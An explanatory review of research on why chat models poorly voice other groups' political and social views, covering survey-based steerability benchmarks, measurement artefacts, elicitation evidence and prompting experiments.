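# Why chat models fail to voice other groups' views: telling missing capability from trained disposition

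## What poor steerability is, and what could cause it

A language model can answer a question in its usual way or as somebody else would. Survey researchers want models to answer as other people would so that they can test a questionnaire before paying human respondents. A model also needs this ability to give suitable advice to users whose values differ from the ones it usually expresses. Many chat models, which companies tune to act as assistants, do this badly, and their answers alone rarely show whether they lack the ability or training has made them less likely to use it.

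Suppose someone asks a chat model whether gun laws should be stricter, telling it to answer first as a very liberal Democrat and then as a very conservative Republican, and it says yes both times. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured this kind of failure on questions from the American Trends Panel, a standing survey panel run by the Pew Research Center. They kept political questions on which majorities of more than 65% in those two groups gave opposite answers, and reduced each question to two answers. On the 374 questions they set aside for testing, before they did any training of their own, the model took the liberal group's position 82% of the time when the prompt named no group. When they steered it towards each group in turn, it gave both groups' majority answers correctly on only 46% of the questions. On the other 54%, it either gave both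 groups the same answer or swapped their answers.

*Steerability* is how well a model gives the answers of a specified group or value system when told to. The *default view* is the answer it gives when no group or perspective is specified. The 82% describes the default view and the 46% describes steerability, and as Dierking and colleagues stress, neither implies the other. A model can lean entirely to one side by default and still be fully steerable. For example, an assistant that suggests a recipe with meat by default does nothing wrong if it switches when told the user is vegan.

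Some test designs therefore measure the default separately. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) runs each model once without a persona, as a control, and then under five political personas. Results in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggest that even a model's default answers may be fitted to an imagined listener, which would make this control less neutral. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner would prefer, models picked one typical of Democrats 75% of the time. Introducing the questioner as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the models' own answers slightly away from those of real Democrats (by 0.035 and 0.032 on a normalised distance).

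### Three forms of pluralism

Steerability is one of three things people may want when they ask for a model that serves people of differing views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave them names:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. On gun laws it would present the main positions and commit to none.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model gives the answer that follows from whichever perspective the user specifies.
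- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If 60% of a country wants stricter laws, so do 60% of the model's answers.

Survey-based tests usually mix the steerable and distributional forms. They name a group and compare the model's spread of answers with the group's real spread, so a model that always gives the group's majority answer can still score badly because it never gives the minority one.

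A useful check is *group separation*, the difference between a model's answers for two groups relative to the difference between the groups' real answers. A model that ignores the instruction has a separation of zero and will do no better than a *group-blind baseline*, which predicts answers from the question alone. Separation can also be too high. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that models given full demographic profiles of real respondents produced a gap between Democrats and Republicans 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap. Sorensen and colleagues had warned that broadly defined groups invite this sort of stereotyping. A model that exaggerates the gap is responding to the group's name, but it is still poorly steerable because it caricatures the group's answers.

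### What post-training changes

A *base model* is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. *Post-training* is the later training that makes it an assistant, and the result is a *chat model* (papers also write "instruction-tuned" or "aligned"). In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. They then train the model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting from where it started. Direct preference optimisation has the same goal but trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

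The mathematics of the reward-based methods shows how a model can stop voicing a view without losing it. In the ideal solution, which Dierking and colleagues restate, the new probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*)),

where π₀ is the starting model, *r* the reward, and β grows as the penalty on drift weakens. If every response on one side of an issue earns at least Δ more reward than every response on the other, the odds in favour of the rewarded side rise by a factor of at least exp(βΔ). Take βΔ = 3, an invented value: two views that began at even odds end at about 20 to 1, or 95% against 5%. The disfavoured view has become rare, but it is still there.

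The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so in theory rewarding one side on neutral prompts does not change the answer to a prompt that names a group. But real networks share their weights across all prompts, so training on one kind of prompt can change the answers to another. Controlled experiments with one-sided training have found this effect.

A poor score has two broad explanations, though some failures fit neither. *Missing capability* means the model lacks the knowledge or skill to produce the group's answers. *Trained disposition* means the model has both, but post-training has made it tend not to use them.

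### Candidate causes

*Political Plasticity* (2026) reports consistent and stark differences between models in how much context changes their political answers. It leaves open whether architecture, training or alignment strategy is responsible, which matters because each cause calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has learnt too little about what the group thinks | More text or survey data from the group |
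| Missing skill | The model has facts about the group but cannot turn them into an answer to a new question | Practice on the task, or worked examples in the prompt |
| Read-out failure | Information about the group is present inside the model but does not shape its answers | Another answer format, a light fine-tune, or an intervention on the model's internals |
| Failed recognition | The model does not pick out which answer the stated view calls for | Training on matching answers to views |
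| Refusal | The model declines to take on the view | Different refusal training, or none if the developer intended the refusal |
| Faulty measurement | The test misreports what the model does | A better test |

Missing knowledge is the most obvious explanation for groups that wrote little of a model's training text, but a good score does not rule it out. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely one model's stated opinion percentages matched the World Values Survey, a large international survey. Mongolia came second, although the model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents spread their answers nearly evenly over the options, so a model that spreads its percentages evenly will match them even if it knows nothing about Mongolia.

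A model that knows a group's opinions but does not use that knowledge differs from one that lacks it, because its accuracy can depend on how it is asked. Liu and colleagues asked three chat models for a group's opinions in two ways. They requested a list of percentages, and they also told the model to answer as a typical member of the group and read off the probability it gave each answer letter. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. The percentages also matched the real distributions better, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 out of 1, against 0.77 to 0.80 for the letter probabilities.

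Most of that advantage comes from the spread of the answers, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the models know more than they act on. The letter probabilities concentrate on one or two options, while human answers are spread fairly evenly. When Liu and colleagues scored only the top answer, the two methods did about equally well (for Llama-3.1-70B the letter probabilities did slightly better, 0.813 against 0.791). The 37% therefore measures how often the two methods disagree, and we can't assume that the stated percentages are right whenever they do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also points to a problem with spread. On six of 50 survey items, its simulated respondents, both Democrats and Republicans, collapsed to a single answer. A revised procedure cut that to two items and moved the pooled answers closer to the distribution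 the model gives when asked to describe it.

Researchers can hardly tell missing skill from read-out failure by behaviour alone, because in both cases the model holds relevant information and answers badly. They therefore look at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They can train a *probe*, a small predictor that reads some property from the activations, without changing the model itself. They can also change the activations during a run to shift the output, which is called *activation steering*. Post-training may or may not cause a read-out failure, so this kind of failure belongs with neither missing capability nor trained disposition.

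In a *recognition test*, a model picks the answer that fits a stated view without being asked to adopt that view. Dierking and colleagues use it to split failures into "won't", where the model recognises the right answer but does not give it when told to, and "can't", where it fails at both. In the Pew case, the model passed recognition for both groups on only 13% of the questions, well below the 25% expected from two independent coin tosses, while steering worked on 46%. So on at least 33% of the questions, it gave both groups' answers correctly when told to but failed to identify both in the recognition test. A model cannot do that regularly without some usable information about the groups, so failing the test does not prove that the model lacks knowledge. The test's wording, or a habit of favouring one answer, can also cause failure.

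Refusal may often reflect a trained disposition, but Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, argues that it can equally signal a capability deficit. Of two open chat models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B took on conservative personas readily while Llama-3.1-8B often refused, and Gemma's activations contained about seven times as many distinct features on the political test statements. Switching off a small set of Gemma's political features also made it refuse more. This shows that damage to a model's political representations *can* produce refusals, but not that Llama's refusals arose that way, since the two models also went through different post-training. A test that offers no way to decline hides refusals, which is why *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) lets models decline and analyses avoidance separately from ideological bias.

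Some reluctance is intentional. Sorensen and colleagues want users to be able to steer models to many perspectives "within an acceptable range", and they give hate speech as an example of what a developer may want to disallow. A low score on a perspective that the developer meant to exclude doesn't need fixing, and it is little evidence of whether the model could voice an ordinary conservative or religious view.

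All of this assumes that the test works. In their review of the field, *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that changing how a model is prompted or how its answer is extracted can change the opinion it gives. Faults of this kind have to be fixed before the other explanations are worth testing.

### How much a test result should count

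Most of the evidence on these causes comes from *elicitation*: any attempt to bring out an ability the model already has, by prompting, fine-tuning or intervention. Its weight depends on a likelihood ratio,

LR = P(result | ability present) / P(result | ability absent).

The odds of "present" after the test are the odds you gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. A result that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, a point that *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) makes about evidence in general. The figures below are invented to illustrate this for three ways of trying to get a group's answers from a model.

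| Attempt (invented figures) | Chance of success if present | Chance of success if absent | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handful of prompts | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tune on 100 examples | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tune on 50,000 examples | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

If we start with a 50% probability that the model already had the ability, success after 100 examples raises it to 80%, because so few examples can change how a model habitually answers but will rarely teach it what a whole group thinks about questions it has not seen. Success after 50,000 examples raises the probability only to about 53%, because the model would probably have learnt the task from that much data even if it had lacked the ability.

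Failure with prompts is only weak evidence that the ability is missing. It is the expected outcome when the ability is absent (0.95), but it is also quite likely when the ability is present (0.70), since a prompt can fail through clumsy wording or an awkward answer format. A failure therefore lowers the probability that the ability is present only from 50% to 42%. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have run into the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only a testing configuration unless it says how the ability was elicited. It cites work by METR, an evaluation organisation, in which the choice of elicitation method mattered more on certain tasks than the choice of model version. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that some further way of improving performance will always exist, so evaluators have no natural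 point at which to stop trying.

Five independent prompt failures, each multiplying the odds that the model has the ability by 0.74, would cut those odds to about a fifth. But five rewordings of one prompt are not independent, since whatever made the first one fail probably made the others fail too. A failed fine-tune should count for more, provided the same recipe has worked on a model known to have the ability. Otherwise the 0.80 figure is an untested assumption about the method.

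Poor steerability can also have more than one cause when the knowledge is "present". A model that post-training has made reluctant and a model with a read-out failure both have knowledge that a small fine-tune might bring out. If the fine-tune is about equally likely to work on either model, its success is evidence against missing knowledge but doesn't change the odds between reluctance and read-out failure.

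## Faults in the measurement that must be ruled out first

A steerability score depends on which questions researchers choose, how they interpret the model's answers and what they compare those answers with. A poor choice in any of these can give a low score to a model that works properly, or a decent score to one that ignores the group entirely.

### OpinionQA and average agreement

For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Several later tests build on it. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. To steer a model toward a group's views, they named the group in the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biographical reply, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the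 answer letters with the group's real answers.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of probability one would have to move, multiplied by how far it has to go, to turn one distribution into the other. The options are numbered in order, so mistaking "a great deal" for "a fair amount" costs less than mistaking it for "not at all". For a model *m*, a group *G* and a set of questions *Q*, steerability is

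S = (1/|Q|) · Σ_q max_c [1 − W(D_m(q; c), D_G(q)) / (N_q − 1)],

where *D_m* and *D_G* are the model's and the group's answer distributions, *N_q* is the number of options and *c* runs over the three prompts. A perfect match scores 1.

Santurkar and colleagues applied this to 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Prompting brought every model except OpenAI's ada modestly closer to the groups' views. The gains were similar for all groups, so the gaps between well represented and poorly represented groups remained.

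Even those gains may be overstated. For each question, the steered score uses whichever of three prompts best matches the group's real answers, while the default score comes from a single prompt. Picking the best of three would raise the score even if the prompts only shifted the answers at random. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another would remove this advantage.

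The nine models are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to current assistants. The scoring method is less dated, but ada's results show a flaw in it. Without steering, ada agreed more closely than the other eight models with all five ideological groups, from the very conservative (0.811) to the very liberal (0.791). It was also the only model that steering did not help.

### Group separation

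An unsteerable model can still agree fairly well with every group. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another agree with a statement, and the model gives 55% for both. With two options, the distance is the difference between the percentages, so the model scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 for the first group and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the second, an average of 0.80. But its group separation is 0/40 = 0, because it gives the same answer for both groups.

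Other models could reach the same average in quite different ways:

| Model's answers for the 70% and 30% groups | Average agreement | Group separation |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 55% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50% and 10% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.80 | 2 |

The model in the second row gets the gap between the groups right but places both 20 points too low. The model in the third row exaggerates the difference between them. Average agreement cannot distinguish these failures, and the second-row model would get a perfect score on separation alone, so a diagnosis needs both measures. Separation should be reported with its sign, because a model that gives each group the other's answers scores −1. It should also be reported by topic, because an exaggerated gap on one issue and a missing gap on another can average out to a normal-looking score.

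Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, measured such gaps directly by telling nine chat models to answer as a man or as a woman and rate, on a six-point scale, how much harm various claims could do to specific groups. On claims about abortion, their figures imply a human gender gap of about 1.8 points. The gap was 3.4 points for a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.4 for GPT-4.1 and −0.1 for GPT-5-mini. Dividing these by the human gap gives separations of about 1.9, 0.2 and −0.1. The older model exaggerated the difference and the newer ones nearly erased it, but the models differ in size, data and post-training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of those is responsible.

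The same study includes two checks that need little or no human data. One is a set of control claims, such as "A circle is round", on which men and women should not differ. Seven of the nine models still showed a statistically significant gap, the largest being 0.72 points. The other check asks the model to answer as an average person. That rating should fall between the ones it gives as a man and as a woman. Neumann and colleagues required this on 80% of the claims, and only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed. A failure is hard to interpret when separation is near zero, because there is then almost no room between the two ratings.

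A test full of near-consensus questions will also make steering look less useful than it is. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally predicted human answers better with a persona prompt than without one on questions where people disagree a lot, but did better without one where people mostly agree.

### STEER-BENCH and its human ceiling

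In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) replaced demographic groups with 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree. For each shared topic, they gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each community, with the communities' names hidden. GPT-4o wrote four-option questions and marked the answer each community would give. Of the 13 chat models tested, the best matched about 65% of these answers, compared with a reported 81% for human experts.

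The answers are "silver labels", GPT-4o's reading of some comments rather than a vote of the members. A model loses marks whenever it disagrees with GPT-4o about what a community thinks, even if the model is right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour models resembling GPT-4o.

The 81% is a doubtful ceiling. It appears to be a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 between GPT-4o's labels and the pooled answers of four volunteers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, not accuracy. With two equally likely options, a kappa of 0.815 means about 91% raw agreement. The sample form shown to the volunteers also offered two options per question, while the models had to choose among four. Because the tasks differed, the 16-point gap doesn't measure how far the models fall short of people. A fair ceiling would require community members to answer the same four-option questions.

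Another problem is that some questions must have the same label for both communities, so they don't test steering. Llama-3.3-70B matched 54.9% of the labels when the prompt named no community and gave no examples. If the two communities' labels always differed, it could expect to match at most about 50%, since one answer cannot match both. With the community's name and 12 of its answers on the same topic in the prompt, the model matched 64.6%. This gain of about ten points is a better measure of steerability than the 64.6% itself. The 719 political and 97 religious questions that Dierking and colleagues kept avoid the problem because the two groups' majorities are always opposed, so a model that gives both groups the same answer fails every question.

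DeepSeek-V3's low scores look like a fault in the test. It got 31.6% without steering, not far above the 25% expected from guessing and well below a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (42.1%), and it stayed between 26% and 32% in all five conditions. Chen and colleagues suggest that its training text was mostly not English. But a model that does this badly even when no community is named may be answering in a form that the scoring script misreads, so someone should check its raw answers before drawing conclusions about its knowledge. The paper also gives Llama-3.1-8B both 43.2% and 54.9% for what seems to be the same condition, so differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

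### A skewed start or unequal movement

A model that leans strongly to one side has little room to move further that way and a lot of room to move back. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, take this starting point into account. They put one or more statements typical of a trait into the prompt, as principles the model is to abide by, and then ask whether it would say other statements about the same trait. Their index for steering in the positive direction is

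γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(p_k, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻).

Here *p* describes the model's answers before steering, and *p_k* describes its answers after *k* statements. *p⁺* and *p⁻* describe a model that always answers in the positive or the negative direction. The index is the share of the whole scale that the model has moved towards the positive end, and it is negative if the model moved towards the negative end instead. A second index measures steering in the negative direction in the same way.

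On political traits, a single statement moved Llama-3-8B by 0.17 of the scale in the positive direction and 0.50 in the negative. This gap could reflect resistance to one side, or just a skewed starting point. Suppose a model agrees with liberal statements 80% of the time, and steering takes it up to 90% or down to 40%. It moves 0.10 of the scale upwards and 0.40 downwards, but covers half the available distance in each direction. If steering instead takes it down only to 70%, it moves 0.10 both ways and looks even-handed, although it covers half the available distance upwards and only an eighth downwards. Separating resistance from the effect of the starting point requires dividing each movement by the room available for it, which Miehling and colleagues call the steering capacity.

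Both effects appeared in the six chat models tested. On openness, Phi-3-mini's unsteered answers were already almost entirely at one end of the scale. The prompt states the principles outright, so a model needs little knowledge of any group to follow them. Resistance that remains after this correction is therefore hard to attribute to missing knowledge. It could come from a trained disposition, but it could also come from weak instruction-following, since the larger models were generally easier to steer.

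### Artefacts that imitate either cause

A habit of choosing by position can look like either a missing capability or a trained disposition. Suppose a model picks the first option 80% of the time for every group. If the liberal answer is always printed first, the model seems to have a liberal default that it cannot leave, as it would with a trained disposition. If researchers average over both orders, the model picks each answer 50% of the time for every group, which looks like ignorance (and would again score 0.80 in the example above). Researchers should therefore run every question in both orders and report how often the choice changes, as well as the average. Scales running from "a great deal" to "not at all" are best reversed, because shuffling them would destroy their order. Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they rearranged the options, but their check doesn't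 rule out the problem in a different model. For yes/no questions, Miehling and colleagues mix statements for and against each trait, so that a preference for "yes" doesn't count as a view.

Reading the probabilities of answer letters causes another kind of error, because the method discards everything except the letters and rescales what is left to 100%. Suppose a chat model would begin with a disclaimer 96% of the time, with A 3% of the time and with B 1% of the time. The test records 75% for A and 25% for B, although the model would hardly ever write either. Miehling and colleagues give a real example. When they asked Llama-3-8B in free text, without steering, whether it often starts arguments, it replied that it was an AI assistant without personal interactions, an answer that a yes/no format cannot record. When they steered the model, its free-text replies did move in the direction their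 index indicated.

Stricter instructions help only partly. Liu and colleagues began their letter-probability prompts with five examples and told the model that answers longer than one character would not be accepted. This probably shifts more probability onto the letters, but it also makes the test less like the way people use a chat model. Researchers can check for this fault by reporting the total probability the letters receive and comparing the letter results with written answers on a sample of the questions. They also need to count the answers they discard. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compares persona prompts with random guessing and with identical prompts that leave out the demographic details. Some outputs in that study could not be parsed, so the number of simulated people differed slightly between models. If a model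 fails to give a usable answer more often for one group than for another, the remaining answers are a biased sample.

Survey noise limits the score of even a perfect model. If 70% of 100 respondents agree, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a model that knew the true figure would still score about 0.96 on average. Keeping only questions with large gaps makes this worse, because chance will have widened some of those gaps, and a perfect model will then show a separation below 1. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the questions with one half of the respondents and scoring with the other half. Comparing the two halves also gives a fair human ceiling. The comparison data of Neumann and colleagues contain about 1,600 ratings for 160 claims, or ten per claim, and only 31% of the raters were women. The gap on any single claim therefore rests on roughly three women's ratings, so only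 the averages over a topic are worth reading.

The last artefact, unlike the earlier ones, makes a model look better than it is. Suppose half of a group wants stricter gun laws, half wants lower taxes, and nobody wants both. A model that gives 50% on each question independently gets both totals right, but a quarter of its simulated people want both. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups. It compared persona prompts on one small model, Phi-3-mini, with versions of the model fine-tuned on Reddit text from each group. The fine-tuned versions came closer to the human totals for most groups. But their pattern of which answers rise and fall together across the groups correlated with the human pattern at only 0.09, against 0.16 for persona prompts. Two random halves of the human respondents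 agreed at 0.999, so survey noise does not explain the shortfall. However, each of these correlations rests on only ten group averages, and they describe how groups differ, not how one person's opinions fit together. A test of individual opinions would have the model answer the whole questionnaire as one person, with its earlier answers in view, and compare its combinations of answers with those of real respondents.

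Steering can also change answers that should have stayed the same. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, divide steering error into miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects, which are changes nobody asked for. They studied requests to rewrite texts, such as making them more formal, rather than group opinions. On their measure of side effects, which runs from 0 to 1, Llama-3.3-70B did best among the Llama models, with a median of 0.718. Side effects are harder to identify when the request is for a group's views. If a model told to answer as a Protestant changes its answers on taxes as well as abortion, only the answers of real Protestants can show whether it should have.

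## Better prompts and in-context examples

The easiest way to test a poorly steerable model is to change only the prompt. A tester can describe the group more fully, show the model some of the group's real answers, or ask it to answer in another form. These changes can raise the score for different reasons, and only some of those reasons are evidence of what the model already knew.

### Three prompts and three answer formats

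*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) varied the prompt and the answer format separately. It tested five chat models, all now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, and Anthropic's Haiku and Opus. It used 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA (a collection of cross-national survey questions), and a new set about 235 books, in which 346 people each said how likely they were to read 26 of them.

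Meister and colleagues used one prompt that named no group. Their *persona* prompt asked the model to simulate an answer from a group, such as Democrats. Their *few-shot* prompt did the same and added five similar questions with the group's true answer percentages. To stop the model from simply copying those percentages, they took the ten most similar questions and kept the five with the most distinct answer distributions.

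The study took each model's answers as letter probabilities, as a string of 30 sampled answers in one reply, or as percentages that the model stated. Anthropic did not provide letter probabilities. The error is the total variation distance, the share of answers one would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the group's. Splitting answers evenly over the options gives an error of 0.363. The table averages the errors over persona and few-shot prompts and all three sets of questions.

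| Model | Stated percentages | 30 sampled answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

All three models that provide letter probabilities do worse than an even split when scored on them, and GPT-4 does worst. When the models are scored on stated percentages, every one beats the even split and GPT-4 comes second. A tester who used only letter probabilities would have badly underestimated GPT-4's knowledge.

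The few-shot prompt usually beat the persona prompt. On the cross-national questions, it cut the error of the stated percentages by between 0.067 (Opus, from 0.275 to 0.208) and 0.093 (Llama, from 0.327 to 0.234). The error of Llama's letter probabilities hardly fell, from 0.462 to 0.449. The examples were lists of percentages, so they also showed the models what a finished answer looks like, which may partly explain why the stated percentages improved so much.

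The gain also depended on the model and the subject. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of about 0.40 with no group named, 0.181 with a persona and 0.179 with examples, so the examples added almost nothing. Opus's error fell from 0.238 with a persona to 0.146 with examples. On the book questions, a persona raised Opus's error from 0.210 to 0.285, while with examples it was 0.207. Averaged over the five models, simulated Democrats had a 25% chance of being very likely to read a given book, when the real figure was 12%. Naming the group seems to have brought out a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers, and the examples corrected much of it.

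Meister and colleagues also gave the OpinionQA and book questions to crowd workers. People's estimates had an error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same material. With five examples, people's error on the book questions fell from about 0.28 to 0.24. No one had trained these people not to voice other groups' tastes, so a gain from examples can be explained without suppressed knowledge.

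### When a model states a distribution better than it samples one

Meister and colleagues call the shortfall between the two formats the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*:

gap = (error of sampled answers / error of stated percentages) − 1.

The gap ran from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. Some of this is noise, because even 30 draws from the group's true distribution miss it by 0.115 on average. If that error and the model's own are independent, they combine as the root of the sum of their squares, which raises GPT-3.5's 0.291 to about 0.313, close to the 0.318 observed. The same calculation for Opus gives about 0.254, well below the observed 0.325. Noise could therefore explain nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap, but most of Opus's is real.

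A model that states a group's distribution well has usable information about the group, which counts against missing knowledge. This doesn't show that post-training stops the model from acting on that information, because the same gap between describing and sampling appears when no group is involved. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o, when told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave the right percentages. The paper also tested seven other sampling prompts, including one with worked examples, on five such tasks. The average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52, against 0.03 for the two prompts that asked for a description. In these tasks the prompt contained the answer, so the model can't have lacked the knowledge, and there was no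 viewpoint for it to avoid.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports a similar split with coins. Models were good at judging whether a series of flips came from a coin with a given bias, but their own flips leaned towards one side. Liu and colleagues' survey results fit this pattern. The mismatch between stated percentages and letter probabilities was 37% when the prompt named a group and 38% when it named none. If the mismatch came mainly from reluctance to speak for other groups, naming a group should have increased it.

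In the survey half of the GPT-4o study, pooling the answers of 100 simulated people per item gave an error of 0.46 on 100 OpinionQA items, while a single request to describe the population's answers gave an error of 0.22. When a sample of the calls was repeated 50 times, 57% of the pairings of person and question returned the same answer every time. A real person would often repeat an answer too. The problem is that the simulated people differ from one another less than real people do.

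Flattening a model's letter probabilities and scoring them again can show whether they are merely overconfident. Meister and colleagues did this with a single number for each set of questions and type of prompt. They chose the number to fit the real answers, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. GPT-4's error fell from 0.550 to 0.273, about the same as for its sampled answers, so its letter probabilities already contained a good deal of information about the groups. Llama's error fell only to 0.469, even though enough flattening turns any probabilities into an even split, with an error of 0.363. The search for the best number therefore probably stopped too early.

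Sampling a model's answers sometimes gives more accurate results than asking it to state a distribution. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when the experimenters sampled their answers. But Centaur-70B, a model made for predicting human behaviour, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions. A test that used only stated distributions would have missed its ability to predict what people do.

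Group separation helps show whether a gap is related to the group. If a model's stated percentages for Democrats and Republicans differ as they should but its sampled answers do not, information about the groups isn't reaching the answers. Either a read-out failure or a trained disposition could explain this, because giving percentages, like taking a recognition test, doesn't require the model to speak as a member of the group. If both formats separate the groups equally well and only the spread differs, the model has a general problem with sampling, and its low score is weak evidence of how it treats those groups.

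### What a gain from examples could mean

Suppose a model predicts rural Republicans' views on a new gun law better after it is given their survey answers on background checks. The model may already have had information about those views and needed a cue to use it. It may have had little information and inferred the views from the background-check answers. Or it may have learnt only that survey answers usually spread over several options, which would improve its predictions for any group. Meister and colleagues think such gains suggest that models lack key information about opinions, but their experiment doesn't rule out the other explanations.

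Changing the examples and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed would help to separate them.

| Examples added to a persona prompt | What they leave out | What a gain over the persona alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The group's answers on unrelated topics | Direct evidence about the topic | The model knows how the group's opinions go together, or has learnt the format |
| Another group's answers to the same questions | Information about the target group | The model has learnt the format, the usual spread, or what people in general think about the topic |
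| The group's answers, shuffled between the questions | The link between question and answer | The model has learnt the format and the usual spread |
| The model's own earlier answers as that person | Any outside information | The model makes better use of what it already had |

Suppose a persona prompt alone gives an error of 0.30. Adding the target group's real answers to five questions lowers the error to 0.22, while adding another group's answers to the same questions instead lowers it to 0.25. Then 0.05 of the 0.08 gain needed no information about the target group, and only the remaining 0.03 depends on whose answers they were.

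The 0.03 improvement could still come from the examples cueing knowledge the model already had or from new information in them. Giving a simple statistical predictor the same five examples, and nothing else about the group, would help tell which. If the predictor improves as much as the model does, the examples were enough to produce the gain. If the model improves more, it is probably adding knowledge from outside the examples. Examples from unrelated topics provide a similar check, since answers about religion or taxes contain no direct evidence about gun laws. These examples could also help by teaching the model the answer format, so the tester should compare them with another group's answers on the same topics.

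The design in the last row of the table is already common. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) gives each simulated respondent up to three of its own previous answers. These answers may make the respondent more consistent, but they cannot give the model any information about real people.

### Demographic profiles

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, ran a control of this kind on demographic profiles. They gave a model eight of a survey respondent's earlier answers and asked it to predict others. They compared predictions made with the respondent's own 15-field demographic record, with a randomly chosen respondent's record, and with no record. They tested eleven open-weight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on two American surveys. For the Pew survey, they used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions on economic inequality.

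The Pew data contain 1,281 clear differences between groups, each of at least five percentage points. The table shows the share that the median model reproduced.

| Profile in the prompt | How the researchers grouped the answers | Differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | By the respondents' real groups | 22.6% |
| The respondent's own | By the respondents' real groups | 41.8% |
| A random respondent's | By the respondents' real groups | 11.6% |
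| A random respondent's | By the profile shown in the prompt | 36% |

The models mostly followed the label. People with incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely than people earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. When Wang and colleagues assigned profiles to respondents at random, the models' answers differed by 51 points between the two incomes shown in the profiles, but by only 2 points between respondents who really had those incomes. Since the profiles contain no answers to survey questions, the models must already have learned that richer people are more likely to hold these investments. A correct difference produced by a label alone is therefore better evidence of existing knowledge than a larger gain from a prompt full of the group's real answers.

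With the right profile in the prompt, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. Over all 1,281 differences, the median group separation was about 0.2. Roman Catholics are 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups in the wrong order. When given full profiles, the models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* made the opposite error and exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The direction of the error may depend on the groups and questions tested.

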